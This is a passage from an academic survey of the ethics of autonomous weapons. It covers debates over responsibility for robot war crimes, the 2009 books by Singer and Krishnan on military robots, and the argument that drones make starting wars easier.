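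The comparison with child soldiers also combines two different deficiencies. We excuse children because they don't fully understand what they are doing. That excuse would not apply to Sparrow's aircraft, which has full knowledge of the situation and its likely consequences but, unlike children, cannot suffer. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a machine can be too independent for us to blame its makers and still not be a proper object of blame, though Sparrow may be right that it can.

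### "Slave morality"

Lin and colleagues gave one of the first replies to Sparrow in their 2008 report. In a chapter on risk, they present his argument as one about consent. On their reading, nobody can give "morally responsible consent" to what an autonomous robot does, so nobody is responsible for the risk, and using the robot is immoral.

This is not a fair summary. Consent plays no part in Sparrow's argument, although he does discuss the officer's knowing acceptance of a risk, which is something like consent. Consent is also different from responsibility, since a careless driver is responsible for a crash without having consented to it. The new version also leaves out what Sparrow thought an army owes to the people it kills and their relatives.

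Lin and colleagues first compare training a robot for war to raising a child for a military career. We allow parents to do this even though the child may choose another life, which suggests that we could allow the robot's training too. They see that the comparison works poorly because a child develops free will. It also doesn't address Sparrow's question, since a child who grows up to be a soldier can stand trial.

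Their main reply is that robots should have a "slave morality". The phrase comes from Nietzsche, but Lin and colleagues mean only that the robot would have no final goals of its own. It could choose how to carry out its orders but not what they were for. A human slave or a Nazi soldier could have disobeyed, so we can blame them for following immoral orders. A properly programmed robot could disobey only by mistake. It is therefore a tool, and people are responsible for their choice of tools. The commander is responsible for the robot's crimes, unless someone deliberately misprogrammed it or the manufacturer made it badly and the commander didn't know.

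Lin and colleagues spend some time showing that the robot cannot be morally responsible, which Sparrow also believes. They disagree with him about the commander, but argue that point only briefly. Their argument is reasonable for a hammer or a rifle, because the user knows what those will do, but the dispute is over whether it also applies to a tool that behaves in ways its user doesn't expect.

They say that a robot may use machine learning to find better means to its goals, but must never be able to rewrite the goals themselves, which include the laws of war and the rules of engagement. They call the danger that it might rewrite them "rampancy". If engineers could guarantee that the goals stayed fixed, Sparrow's aircraft could not decide to kill prisoners to avoid having to guard them.

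A slave morality deals with disobedience, but it would not prevent crimes caused by unpredictable errors, which were Matthias's main concern. A rule against attacking people who have surrendered is useful only if the robot can recognise surrender, and it may have learned to do that from experience. The robot could keep the rule and still learn to ignore white flags held at an odd angle. The commander could foresee this no better than a deliberate choice by the robot.

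Lin and colleagues seem less sure in a later chapter, where they say that simply naming the commander "may oversimplify matters". If poor testing missed a design fault, the manufacturer or the official who bought the robot might be to blame.

### Asaro and the law of liability

Lin and colleagues give another answer in the same report, in a chapter on law for which they credit Asaro's help. They begin with the law that applies to toasters and cars, leaving aside what a robot thinks or intends. Under that law, a manufacturer is negligent if it fails to warn customers of a known danger or to take proper care over dangers it should have foreseen. One example is a toy robot that fires small plastic missiles that children choke on.

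Courts can also divide responsibility for an accident, holding one party 10 per cent responsible and another 90 per cent. When a robot does harm, the fault may lie partly with the people who designed its object recognition, partly with the supplier of a bad camera, and partly with an owner who used it in the wrong place.

Two people may each be partly responsible for a robot's war crime even if it would be unfair to put the whole blame on either. This is a useful correction to Sparrow, who asks in turn whether the programmers, the officer and the machine can answer for the crime. In most real disasters with complicated machines, investigators find several people who made smaller mistakes.

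But dividing liability among several parties doesn't make any of them guilty of a crime. The chapter explains that civil law compensates people for their losses, while criminal law punishes wrongdoing. If a programmer, a camera supplier and an officer were each slightly careless, a court might order them to pay the families of the dead, but nobody would have committed murder. Even compensation is doubtful in war, since foreign civilians rarely have a practical way to sue the army that bombed them. And if every party took proper care, there may have been no negligence at all. Lin and colleagues call the question of what risks a maker can foresee in a learning machine "deep and vexing".

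The chapter also looks for legal models for the robot itself. The law treats children as persons for some purposes and not others, so it might one day do the same with robots. It also punishes companies, although, in a remark usually attributed to the 18th-century Lord Chancellor Edward Thurlow, they have "no soul to damn and no body to kick". A fine hurts a company because companies exist to make money, but it is hard to think of an equivalent for a robot. The chapter compares destroying a dangerous robot to destroying a dangerous animal, which prevents further harm but isn't really a punishment.

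Asaro later returned to the subject in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, which treats legal liability as closely connected to moral responsibility.

### Arkin's checkboxes

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, replied to Sparrow by name. They objected that armies already used weapons that kill with some autonomy, such as cruise missiles and the Phalanx gun, and that most people don't consider these unethical. Sparrow had already said much the same about existing weapons. They also thought Sparrow had overlooked the possibility of building the laws of war into the robot.

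To address the question of responsibility, Arkin's design includes a responsibility advisor, which prepares people for a mission. It asks operators to confirm that they have had the right training and to say when they had it. It then shows them every rule that requires the robot to use force on this mission, with an explanation, and they have to tick a box for each one. It also shows how ethicists judged similar missions in the past, and operators must confirm that they have considered these opinions. Only then can someone give the final authorisation.

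Arkin and colleagues divided responsibility among the operator, whoever writes the rules of engagement, and whoever translates those rules into code. If an emergency seems to justify breaking the laws of war, only a human may override the robot's limits, after a warning, and that person is responsible for the result.

They answered Matthias by restricting what the robot may learn. The parts that apply the ethical rules would not use neural networks or similar methods. Changes to the rules could take effect only between missions, and the system would have to explain them to the operator first. Matthias had said that people can check and correct a program that stores its knowledge as explicit rules.

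This is a better answer to Matthias than the slave morality, because it is meant to let the operator know what the machine will do. It is also more restrictive, since the robot can't adapt its rules during a battle. But the operator learns from the boxes only what the robot is supposed to do with a target once it has labelled it, not how often it will mistake a civilian for a fighter. Telling civilians from fighters would probably depend on the kind of learning that Arkin and colleagues kept out of the ethical parts.

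The advisor could also shift blame down the chain of command. A junior operator, under orders and short of time, may tick twenty boxes without reading them closely, as people do when they accept software terms. The operator would then be on record as having accepted responsibility, even though a superior officer had chosen the mission. Arkin and colleagues wrote that it would be "naïve" to expect the advisor to solve every problem of responsibility.

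### Reprogramming and the "blank check"

In a 2012 chapter, the Dutch philosophers Lokhorst and van den Hoven questioned Sparrow's view of punishment. According to *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013), Lokhorst and van den Hoven suggested that engineers might give robots the ability to suffer. They also suggested that instead of punishing a robot, people could reprogram it so that it would not do the same thing again.

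Champagne and Tonkens object that Sparrow had already allowed for robots that suffer. Those robots could take the blame themselves, so they leave no gap in responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens also say that reprogramming a robot may prevent another crime but does not punish the first.

The strength of this objection depends on the purpose of punishment. If the purpose is to prevent crimes, a reliable repair works better than prison, and engineers can install it in every copy of the robot. If the purpose is to make wrongdoers suffer as they deserve, a repair doesn't achieve it. A repair also doesn't meet Sparrow's demand that somebody answer to the victims' relatives, although an honest investigation would at least tell them what happened.

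Champagne and Tonkens object equally to slave morality and to Arkin's advisor, on the grounds that both replace the machine Sparrow asked about, which sets its own ends, with one that doesn't. They compare this to saying that serial killers would be no problem if they were kittens. The complaint is fair as philosophy, but refusing to build the dangerous kind of machine is a perfectly good policy, and Sparrow could hardly object to it.

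Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high rank, such as a general or a president, should agree in advance to take the blame for whatever the robots do, even if that person did not cause the crime in any other way. They call this "blank check" responsibility. Accepting it would be a condition of holding the office, and the holder would also get credit for the robots' good deeds. They compare this to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for what the officers on board do even when nobody can trace a particular act to the captain. They argue that the army should not use the robots if nobody is willing to accept this responsibility.

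The proposal partly answers Sparrow's conclusion, because an officer who freely agreed to take the blame has much less reason to complain of unfairness. It might also make leaders more careful, since the person who signs has a strong reason to demand good tests first.

It is less clear that a signature can make someone guilty. If an innocent man volunteers to go to prison for a murder his brother committed, the court should refuse, however sincere he is. Champagne and Tonkens admit that their idea resembles scapegoating, and say that consent removes what is arbitrary about it. But the families in Sparrow's case wanted the person responsible for the deaths, and a willing substitute is not that person. Captains are also a slightly misleading example, because they can train, watch and discipline their officers.

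The blank check proposal is most convincing when the signer also orders the robots into battle. That person has knowingly risked other people's lives and deserves blame if the risk was reckless. But they would deserve that blame even if they hadn't signed, so the signature mainly prevents them from claiming later that they didn't know the risk. The proposal also needs a court that is able and willing to try a general or a president, which victims of war crimes have rarely been able to rely on.

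Philosophers still disagree about whether there is a responsibility gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* names Matthias and Sparrow as the main thinkers who say there is. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) holds that commanders remain answerable and that the real ethical problem is unpredictable behaviour.

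## The books of 2009 and the claim of a revolution in war

The argument over responsibility was mostly about one imagined aircraft, but in 2009 two political scientists wrote about whole armies. Singer's *Wired for War* was a popular account of how robots were changing war, and Krishnan's *Killer Robots* was an academic study of the law and ethics of autonomous weapons. Arkin's book of the same year had a narrower subject, his design for a robot that obeys the laws of war.

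### Singer's interviews

Singer spent nearly four years on *Wired for War*. His short explanation for writing it is that "robots are frakin' cool", and his longer one is that scholars of war were ignoring them. At a Washington conference on the revolution in military affairs, he sat through several hours of talks without hearing robots mentioned. He had met the same attitude when he wanted to study companies that rent out soldiers, and a professor told him to quit graduate school and write for Hollywood. Such companies had about 180,000 people in Iraq by the time of *Wired for War*.

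He read twenty years of each American service's professional journals. He also interviewed four-star generals, nineteen-year-old specialists, drone pilots, robot makers, science fiction writers and a group of Iraqi insurgents. He defends using their stories by saying that one story may be an anecdote, "but a collection of them is data", though whether that is true depends on how balanced the collection is.

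He relied heavily on the people who made and sold the robots for information about them, and this shows in his account of SWORDS, a tracked robot with a machine gun. He reports that it hit the bull's-eye with seventy shots out of seventy, and he lists street patrols and sniping among the missions it had already carried out. That list is hard to reconcile with the Army's account, in which the three SWORDS robots in Iraq stayed behind sandbags in fixed positions.

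### Counting the robots

American forces invaded Iraq in 2003 with no ground robots. By Singer's count they had 150 at the end of 2004, 2,400 a year later and 5,000 at the end of 2006, and he expected up to 12,000 by the end of 2008. The Army's main invasion force had a single drone, and by 2008 the United States owned 5,331.

The growth was real, but the figures changed meaning as people repeated them. Singer (2009), in *Military Robots and the Laws of War*, put about 12,000 ground robots in Iraq. Brookings' *Wired for War*, an article with the same title as the book, gives 12,000 as the whole American inventory. Sharkey found estimates from 6,000 to 12,000. The review in American Scientist described more than 5,000 drones as flying over Iraq and Afghanistan, but the United States owned 5,331 in total.

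Singer's totals also count very different machines equally. The Raven is a four-pound aircraft that a soldier launches by hand to see over the next hill. The number in service rose from 25 to 800 in the first two years of the Iraq war, while the number of Predators, which are much larger aircraft, had reached only about 180 by 2007. In 2013, according to Campa, the United States had 7,332 Ravens and 112 of the larger Reapers. Most ground robots looked for bombs. Only a small share of the machines in the totals could kill anyone, and a person fired the weapons on nearly all of those.

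### Who fights

Singer's main thesis is that earlier inventions changed how people fight, whereas robots change "the very identity of who fights". He sees robots as part of a broader change in who fights. He told Dabringer that the usual picture of a warrior, a man in uniform who serves his country out of patriotism, no longer fits. More than a tenth of the world's combatants are under 18, and in Iraq the United States had more private contractors than allied troops on its side.

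The comparison is a little forced, because children and contractors make decisions in a fight, while a bomb-disposal robot is steered by a soldier. The thesis works better for Predator crews, whose experience of war was new. One pilot told Singer that he spent twelve hours firing missiles at people in Iraq, drove home, and was talking to his children about their schoolwork twenty minutes later.

Singer reported that many remote drone crews had at least as much combat stress as some units in the war zone. He gave several reasons. The crews switch between war and family every day, sometimes for years, without the break that soldiers get when a deployment ends. They don't unwind together after a mission as a squadron does. They may also watch a target for days before they kill it and then see the result, whereas a bomber pilot has already flown away. In one case, the crew of an unarmed drone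 could only watch as American soldiers died below.

It remained unclear how common this was. In the same volume, Canning and Dabringer mention newer Air Force reports suggesting that the effects might be "a lot less substantial" than people assumed. Singer also describes the opposite danger, that distance makes killing too easy. An officer who had led a Predator operation noticed that crews could forget there were real people at both ends. Both reactions are believable, and an air force would respond to them very differently, but Singer's interviews don't show which is more common.

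Soldiers on the ground grew fond of their robots. One, in tears, brought the remains of a bomb-disposal robot to a repair shop and refused a replacement because he wanted "Scooby Doo" back. Another ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot, though robots were meant to keep soldiers out of danger. Singer suggests that this attachment may be partly built into the brain, because "mirror neurons" fire when people see something alive and also when they see robots. This description is wrong, since mirror neurons respond to actions, both one's own and other people's. A simpler explanation is that these robots had saved the soldiers' lives.

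Singer's best-known story is more ambiguous than he suggests. After a bomb destroyed his team's robot, a Navy chief wrote to the manufacturer praising the robot's bravery. In Dabringer's interview, Singer presents this as a letter of condolence from a grieving unit. But the chief also wrote that losing a robot at least meant he didn't have to break the news to anyone's mother. American Scientist read this as relief, which seems at least as likely as grief.

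### What people in the field would not discuss

In *Robots at War*, a long extract from the book, Singer (2009) describes how people in the field avoided the question of what would happen to the human role as armed robots became more capable. When the question came up, specialists and officers changed the subject or insisted that there would always be a human in the loop. Staff of the International Red Cross told Singer that too much was already going wrong in the world for them to spend time on robots. Helen Greiner of iRobot, whose machines could by then carry a shotgun, thought that Asimov would have found the company "cool as hell".

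Some roboticists did object, and Singer gave a chapter to those who refused military work. A year later, *The Ethics of Killer Applications* attributed other roboticists' silence partly to the difficulty of communicating across fields. A less kind explanation is that many of them depended on the Pentagon for money. Singer reports that Foster-Miller, which made SWORDS, did roughly 90 per cent of its business in defence and security.

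Singer also argued that having a human "in the loop" already meant less than people claimed. His main example was the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. Arkin had used the same case to show how people under stress fit new facts to what they already believe, but Singer blamed trust in the ship's Aegis computer, which displayed the airliner as a fighter. None of the 18 people in the command crew challenged it, although the plane was broadcasting a civilian signal. The Navy's investigation fits Arkin's reading better, since it found that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew had misread its data. Singer's stronger example is from 2003, when Patriot missile batteries classified two allied aircraft as Iraqi rockets and the operators, with seconds to decide, let the classification stand.

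Like Sparrow, Singer expected jammed radio links and the pace of battle to erode the rule requiring human approval. A sniper, for example, may escape while someone decides whether to shoot back. He added staff costs as another pressure. An army saves money on personnel only if one person supervises several robots, but controlling two drones instead of one cut operators' performance by half on average. This makes the prediction more convincing, because the pressure to save on staff exists even when events move slowly.

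Elsewhere Singer blurs the difference between remote control and autonomy. He writes that Predators had "begun to kill on their own", meaning that they had begun to carry their own missiles, though a crew still fired them. He also says that man's monopoly of warfare "is being broken", and names the Predator, SWORDS, the unarmed Global Hawk and two bomb-disposal robots, none of which chose whom to kill. The weapon in his survey that comes closest to doing so is the land version of the Phalanx gun, which shoots at rockets and mortar shells.

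### Krishnan on law and fairness

Krishnan came to robots from political philosophy and the privatisation of war, where he found that Singer had already written a book on that subject. He summarised the findings of *Killer Robots* for Dabringer in 2010. He defines autonomous weapons broadly, from mines to machines that learn. He calls them devices rather than tools because soldiers place them on the battlefield and the weapons then do what they are supposed to do.

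Krishnan thought existing law was "utterly unprepared" for robots but did not forbid them. A weapon that can't generally tell civilians from fighters may still be lawful where there are no civilians. The analyst David Isenberg held that customary law requires a human in the loop. Krishnan replied that armies had long used mines that trigger themselves, that nobody had treated automated weapons as a crime in themselves, and that it would be hard to prove afterwards whether a person had been in the loop. The precedent of mines is weaker than he suggests because, as he acknowledged, anti-personnel mines are outlawed, and the mines that remain legal are for ships and vehicles. It supports Canning's proposal to aim robots at weapons more than it supports aiming them at people.

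Krishnan's moral argument is more original. He thinks that even if an autonomous weapon never made a mistake and killed only enemy fighters, the result might still look like a massacre, because one side risked nothing. He concedes that the laws of war don't require a fair fight and that commanders don't want one. One could add that for a century artillery and bombers have been killing people who can't shoot back.

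But he seems to value people's reluctance to kill most of all. If soldiers become "managers of violence" who feel no guilt about what a device does, more people may die, even if all of them are lawful targets. For the same reason, he mentions the argument that bombers with nuclear weapons should keep their crews. He himself raises the suggestion that armies could spare drone crews their distress by letting software choose the targets, but on his view some of that distress is useful.

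He doubted that states would accept a complete ban and proposed limits instead:

- Armies should use autonomous weapons only for defence, in places where they are unlikely to harm civilians.
- States should keep the technology from authoritarian governments, terrorists and private military companies.
- Nobody should build superintelligent computers that control weapons, or systems that retaliate automatically.
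- The major powers should cap their numbers of offensive unmanned weapons, whether or not a person controls them.

The cap is the cleverest of these because inspectors can count aircraft, even though they could not see whether new software had made a Predator autonomous. But a country would gain nothing under the cap by keeping a person in control. "Defensive" is also a loose limit, since the South Korean sentry gun is defensive and aims at people.

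Krishnan also wanted Western governments to stop using drones to kill terrorism suspects. He feared a kind of war based on assassination, and recalled the CIA's Phoenix Program in Vietnam, in which 20,000 South Vietnamese died.

### How readers responded

Singer wanted to reach both leaders and the public, so he filled his book with films, jokes and characters, and he ended by asking whether it is our machines or us that are wired for war. Krishnan wrote for scholars and worked mainly from law and just war theory. He told Dabringer that he still had no final answer to what justifies killing without risk, but he made firmer proposals than Singer, who mostly listed questions that lawmakers should settle.

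SpaceDaily called the change that Singer described the most fundamental in the conduct of war since gunpowder. An interviewer for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was more sceptical, and asked Singer where he had found the nerve to write about robots in the middle of two "decidedly low-tech wars" (CNAS 2009). Singer replied by citing the number of robots. This shows that soldiers found robots useful, but the ground robots were largely a response to roadside bombs that insurgents made from scrap, which supports the interviewer's description of the wars as low-tech. Canning's complaint about Krishnan's book was narrower. Krishnan admitted that Canning was not entirely happy with how the book presented his argument.

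Sparrow did not review either book, but he told Dabringer that much of the enthusiasm for military robots came from a "gee whiz" feeling. He said manufacturers' presentations, in which everything works, had a surprising influence on what governments bought. He thought the Predator was the wrong weapon for Afghanistan because winning there meant gaining the support of Afghans. Its strikes killed civilians and probably lost that support.

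### What would count as a revolution

A revolution in military affairs is a change so large that older ways of fighting become obsolete or secondary. American strategists used the phrase constantly in the 1990s. Brookings' *Beware the RMAnia* traces some revolutions to a single technology, such as gunpowder, others to a new way of organising the state for war, as under Napoleon, and others to a combination of technologies, as in the German blitzkrieg. Cooper's *Another View of the Revolution in Military Affairs* reports that almost everyone in the debate had come to accept that new weapons alone are not enough for a revolution. The usual test, given in Military Strategy Magazine, requires new weapons, organisations and doctrine together.

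In the 1990s the Pentagon expected an information revolution in war, in which networks of sensors and computers would "lift the fog of war" and make victory easy. Singer dismisses this idea as a by-product of the dotcom boom and says that robotics is the real revolution. Krishnan was also sceptical of the information revolution, and had at first doubted that robots would help much against guerrillas.

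By the usual test for a revolution in war, Singer's evidence in 2009 was thin. Armies had new machines and some new arrangements, such as Predator crews who stayed in Nevada while the mechanics went to the Persian Gulf. But drones mostly helped soldiers do what they were already doing, and they did not decide the war in Afghanistan, where the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021. Singer compares robots to the tanks, aircraft and submarines of the First World War, which he writes "didn't really change the fundamentals of war". His book makes a much larger claim, suggesting that robots may matter more than the atomic bomb. *Revolutionary Technologies, International Politics*, a later book chapter, still describes the revolutionary potential of robots in battle as largely unrealized.

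### The forecasts and what happened

Singer limited himself to technologies already in use or built as prototypes, but he also repeated many forecasts by officials and engineers. The table compares some of these forecasts with what happened.

| Forecast | Source of the forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army brigades with 330 unmanned vehicles and 300 manned ones | US Army | 2015 | The Pentagon ended the programme in 2009 |
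| Tests of a combat drone on aircraft carriers | US Navy | About 2012 | The X-47B took off from and landed on a carrier in 2013 |
| A fleet of 51 Global Hawks | US Air Force | 2012 | 35 in service in 2013 |
| Wars with tens of thousands of drones | An Air Force general | No date | True of the war in Ukraine |
| Humanoid robots in infantry combat | Scientists and officers in a survey | 2020 (scientists), 2025 (officers) | No army has made them a regular part of its infantry |
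| Autonomous robots as the norm in battle | Joint Forces Command | About 2025 | Not yet the norm |
| Cars without drivers | Robert Finkelstein, an engineer | 2015 to 2030 | Driverless taxis run in several American cities |

Campa reports the results for the X-47B and the Global Hawk. The forecasts were most accurate where a prototype was already flying, and least accurate where they depended on Congress continuing to fund a huge programme or on a robot doing everything a foot soldier does. Singer had good reason to doubt the Army's brigades. His history chapter describes the Aquila, a small drone for which the Army planned to spend $560 million on 780 aircraft. The Army kept adding requirements, and by 1987 it had spent over $1 billion on a few prototypes. Singer was more careful about humanoid soldiers, warning that the survey's dates could be "way off" and quoting Finkelstein's later guess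 of 2035.

He correctly predicted to Dabringer that the next generation of improvised bombs would fly. By 2017 Islamic State was dropping grenades from small drones in Iraq. Krishnan thought robotic terrorism was still hypothetical, since terrorists tend to keep to methods that work, and he expected radio jammers to counter it. Krishnan also said that the ideal target for an autonomous weapon, an armoured column crossing uninhabited country, belonged to the 1980s and was very unlikely to appear again. Russia sent armoured columns into Ukraine in 2022, though through inhabited country.

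The war in Ukraine is much better evidence for a revolution than anything available in 2009. Both sides use huge numbers of cheap drones, tanks and trucks near the front have become easy targets, and in 2024 Ukraine made unmanned systems a separate branch of its armed forces. But the war has not developed as either author expected. Singer had made fun of early ground robots that trailed a fibre-optic cable, because an enemy could disable them by cutting it with scissors. Thousands of Russian and Ukrainian drones now trail such cables, because radio jamming does not affect them. The cable also lets a person stay in control, and as far as outsiders can tell, people still choose most of the targets.

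The United States was slower to plan for large numbers of cheap machines. In August 2023, more than fourteen years after *Wired for War* appeared, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months.

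## Whether robots make it easier to start a war

A government with thousands of cheap robots could attack another country without losing any of its own people. Several of the founding authors thought that such a government would go to war more often. Their threshold argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Leaders hesitate to start wars partly because they expect their own soldiers to die and voters to blame them.
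2. Robots reduce the number of those deaths.
3. Leaders who have robots will therefore hesitate less and start more wars.
4. Some of these additional wars will be unjust or needless.

The argument that robots make it easier to start a war applies to remotely operated robots as well as autonomous ones. A remotely operated Predator protects its crew as well as an autonomous aircraft would, so keeping a human in the loop doesn't answer the argument. Good conduct in battle doesn't answer it either, because it is a separate matter from the decision to fight.

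The worry that war is becoming easier to start is older than the robot debate. Conetta (2002), in *The "New Warfare" and the New American Calculus of War*, complained that American policy had come to accept "a lowered threshold for the use of force", and named the collapse of the Soviet Union as an important cause.

### Who made the argument

In "How Just Could a Robot War Be?" (2008), Asaro examines how robots fit into Michael Walzer's version of just war theory. He finds deep contradictions between the principles of war and our intuitions about autonomous weapons. Lin and colleagues credit him with the objection that robots would embolden political leaders.

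Asaro (2010), in *Military Robots and Just War Theory*, an interview with Dabringer, noted that US drones were killing people in Pakistan although the two countries were not at war. To use force there without drones, the United States would have had to get Pakistan's open consent, extend the Afghan war across the border, or risk losing pilots and commandos in secret raids. Drones offered a compromise that Pakistani officials criticised in public but seemed to tolerate. Asaro remarked that advocates of lethal robots were promising to meet the standards of just war theory, while such robots were used most often in a place with no declared war.

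Sharkey thought "body-bag politics" had been a major restraint on American military action since Vietnam. Politicians speak of the Dover test, meaning how much the number of dead will hurt a government's chances at the next election. The test is named after the air base in Delaware where the coffins arrive. Sharkey expected that if there were few coffins, citizens would care mainly about the expense of a foreign war.

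In *Robot Army*, Gordon (2009) quotes Singer's warning that robots "may seduce us into more wars" by appearing to reduce casualties. If that appearance is wrong, a leader could find out only after starting a war.

Some influential politicians who promoted robots seem to have accepted the first premise, that casualties restrain leaders, and wanted machines that would loosen the restraint. According to Singer, Senator John Warner pushed for the unmanned vehicle targets of 2000 mainly because of a growing belief that the public would no longer tolerate casualties after the easy victory in the Gulf War. Such beliefs don't prove the premise. Sparrow called the desire to send robots a "perverse consequence" of the anti-war movement's success in making soldiers' deaths politically damaging.

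Lin and colleagues also attribute a version of the objection to Sparrow's 2007 work, presumably "Killer Robots". They say he objects that robots would make war nearly free of risk for the side that uses them, when war ought to have terrible consequences. "Killer Robots" doesn't contain this argument. Sparrow mentions that armed forces want unmanned aircraft partly to avoid "politically unacceptable" casualties, and he lists the effect of robots on the "threshold of conflict" among open questions that he sets aside to discuss responsibility.

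He did make the argument in his 2010 interview, where he said that the Predator had already had this effect in Pakistan and northern Africa. He also warned that if major powers kept heavily armed drones on permanent patrol just outside each other's airspace, a mistake could start a war that no leader had chosen. Autonomous weapons might increase this danger by putting "a trigger for war into the hands of machines". Lin and colleagues had thought it exceedingly unlikely that robots would start a war inadvertently in the near or medium term.

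### Kahn's paradox

The threshold argument predicts more wars. In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), Paul Kahn, a philosopher at Yale, instead asked what entitles soldiers to kill in a war where they face no danger.

It is ordinarily wrong to kill someone who has done nothing wrong, and many enemy soldiers are conscripts who have done nothing wrong. One traditional justification for killing them is self-defence, since soldiers on each side threaten the other. If one side fights entirely from a safe distance, its enemies no longer threaten it, and this justification fails. Kahn concluded that such a war must become a kind of policing, with different rules of engagement and institutions to control the decision to use force.

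As Sharkey summarises Kahn, police are not allowed to treat bystanders' deaths as collateral damage and may use force only against people who are demonstrably guilty. Under those rules, belonging to an enemy army would not be enough to justify force. Sparrow drew the same conclusion about drones, because an armed member of the Taliban and an unarmed supporter may both want to kill Americans, but neither can reach an operator in Nevada.

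However, Sparrow doubted that the idea of a threat could support Kahn's whole argument. The laws of war allow soldiers to attack enemies who are asleep, and a sleeping soldier is a threat only because he may wake up and fight. Sparrow still thought there was a difference between an enemy who could attack later and one who never could, and in 2010 he was trying to work out what it was.

Another difficulty is that wars rarely leave everyone on one side safe. In Afghanistan, the Taliban couldn't hurt the drone crews, but they were killing American soldiers and Afghan civilians. We don't usually object when a police marksman shoots a hostage-taker from the safety of a rooftop, because the hostage is in danger. Kahn's paradox therefore seems to apply mainly when the people under attack threaten nobody, or when the attacker doesn't know whether they do. That could still include many strikes on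 suspected militants far from any battlefield.

According to Sharkey, Kahn also suggested that a country fighting without risk to its soldiers would expose its civilians to more terrorism, because an enemy who can't reach the soldiers will look for other targets. Asaro worried that drone operators who fight from offices at home would make it easier for terrorists to claim that civilians are legitimate targets. If so, robots would move some of the risk of war from soldiers to civilians, and voters who supported a war because it looked safe would have misjudged the danger.

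### The replies in the Navy report

Lin and colleagues say that the threshold argument has "multiple flaws". They first reply that just war theory already has rules about starting wars, and that using robots doesn't change whether a war is in self-defence, does more good than harm or is a last resort.

The threshold argument is about governments that are tempted to break the rules. A war of conquest is equally wrong with robots or with cavalry, and a government that follows the rules will not start one merely because it can, but neither point refutes the argument. Similarly, the fact that drunk driving is already illegal doesn't show that longer opening hours for bars won't lead to more of it.

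The reply is also not quite right about the rules. Suppose that a war would save 1,000 people from a massacre but kill 600 civilians and 500 of the rescuers' soldiers. On a crude count of lives, the war would do more harm than good, but replacing the soldiers with robots would reverse that. The weapons can therefore affect whether a war is justified, and somebody may have a duty to fight some of the additional wars that robots make possible.

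This is a problem for the fourth premise. Wood (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, points out that the risk to a state's own forces can make it politically difficult to help even a clear victim of aggression. After 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in 1993, the United States was unwilling to send troops to stop the genocide in Rwanda the next year. Fear of casualties probably restrains governments most in wars they could choose to avoid, which include both foolish invasions and rescues. To establish that robots do harm overall, defenders of the threshold argument would have to show that foolish invasions would increase more than rescues, or do more damage.

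The next reply is that the argument would also count against armour, longer-range missiles and battlefield medicine, since they too reduce a country's losses. Lin and colleagues say that if anything that makes war more bearable is wrong, armies should give up their armour and go back to bayonets.

This objection works against anyone who thinks a lower threshold is enough to condemn a weapon. It doesn't show that the threshold stays the same, since armour and field hospitals may also have made some wars easier to start. A more modest version of the threshold argument weighs the harm of the extra wars against the soldiers' lives a technology saves. Field hospitals do well by that measure, partly because they also treat wounded enemies and civilians, and because a government that relies on them still has to send soldiers into danger. Robots could remove nearly all of that danger, so they might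 have a much larger effect on leaders' willingness to go to war.

Lin and colleagues partly concede the point when they write that there is "something sensible" in wanting war to have terrible consequences. They add that if only one country gave up robots, it would be at a disadvantage. That may be so, but it is a reason to seek an agreement with other countries and doesn't show that the threshold argument is wrong.

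They also suggest that an overwhelmingly powerful robot force might prevent wars because nobody would dare to fight it, and say this approach seems to be working reasonably well with nuclear weapons. That suggestion is about attacks on the United States, whereas the threshold argument is about attacks by whoever has the robots. The nuclear example supports the first premise, since nuclear powers avoid fighting each other largely because both would suffer terribly.

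Their last reply is that any lowering of the threshold will probably be temporary, since war without friendly casualties is unrealistic. Sharkey agreed that other countries would soon have robots too. But a government can start a war while it has the advantage, and the war may well continue after that advantage is gone.

Only the last reply could be read as directly disputing that leaders would behave as the argument predicts. It says that the effect will not last long or may not be significant.

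### Strawser's duty to use drones

In "Moral Predators" (2010), the American philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that armed forces are often obliged, not merely allowed, to use unmanned aircraft. He based this on his "principle of unnecessary risk". Someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal should not expose that person to a deadly risk unless taking the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means can't. Under this principle, if a drone can destroy a missile launcher as well as a piloted aircraft can, sending the pilot is wrong.

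Strawser held that the duty to use drones applies only if the military action itself is justified and the drone does not significantly reduce the force's ability to do the job or to fight justly. The safer method must also not violate the demands of justice or make the world worse, and other things must be equal. He defended remotely operated aircraft and did not extend the duty to autonomous weapons.

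Strawser saw drones as one more step in a long history of moving fighters "ever farther" from their enemies, as quoted in 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014). Sparrow largely agreed about distance, observing that crossbows and cruise missiles also kill from far away. He also accepted a duty like Strawser's, provided that the robot can succeed and no other ethical consideration outweighs the benefit. He thought it would often be wrong to risk a pilot when a Predator could do the same task.

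Sparrow could accept this duty and still make the threshold argument because he separated the ethics of using a weapon from the ethics of developing it. An officer who already has a drone should use it to avoid risking a pilot, but a government deciding whether to build a drone fleet also has to consider which missions it will order once it has one. Asaro similarly says that when we think about ethics, we neglect how technologies change our options. A robot may be better than a missile for a given mission, but the government might not have ordered that mission if it had no robots.

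Under Strawser's conditions, a policy of buying drones may still make the world worse if having them leads to many unjustified wars, even though each officer who uses one in a justified operation acts rightly. His argument is convincing as advice to commanders, but it doesn't settle whether governments should buy drones.

### What the evidence shows

Gartzke writes in *Blood and robots* that many people have studied how technology transforms war, but we know little about how new ways of fighting affect the motives for using force. Most people in Moshkina and Arkin's survey accepted the argument that robots make it easier to start a war, but that shows only that they found it plausible.

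Survey experiments are more informative because researchers can describe the same operation to different groups and change only the forces involved. The political scientists James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke did this with Americans and found more support for using drones than for sending ground troops. This fits the threshold argument, but casualties may not fully explain the difference, since ground troops are also harder to withdraw and respondents may have feared a long occupation.

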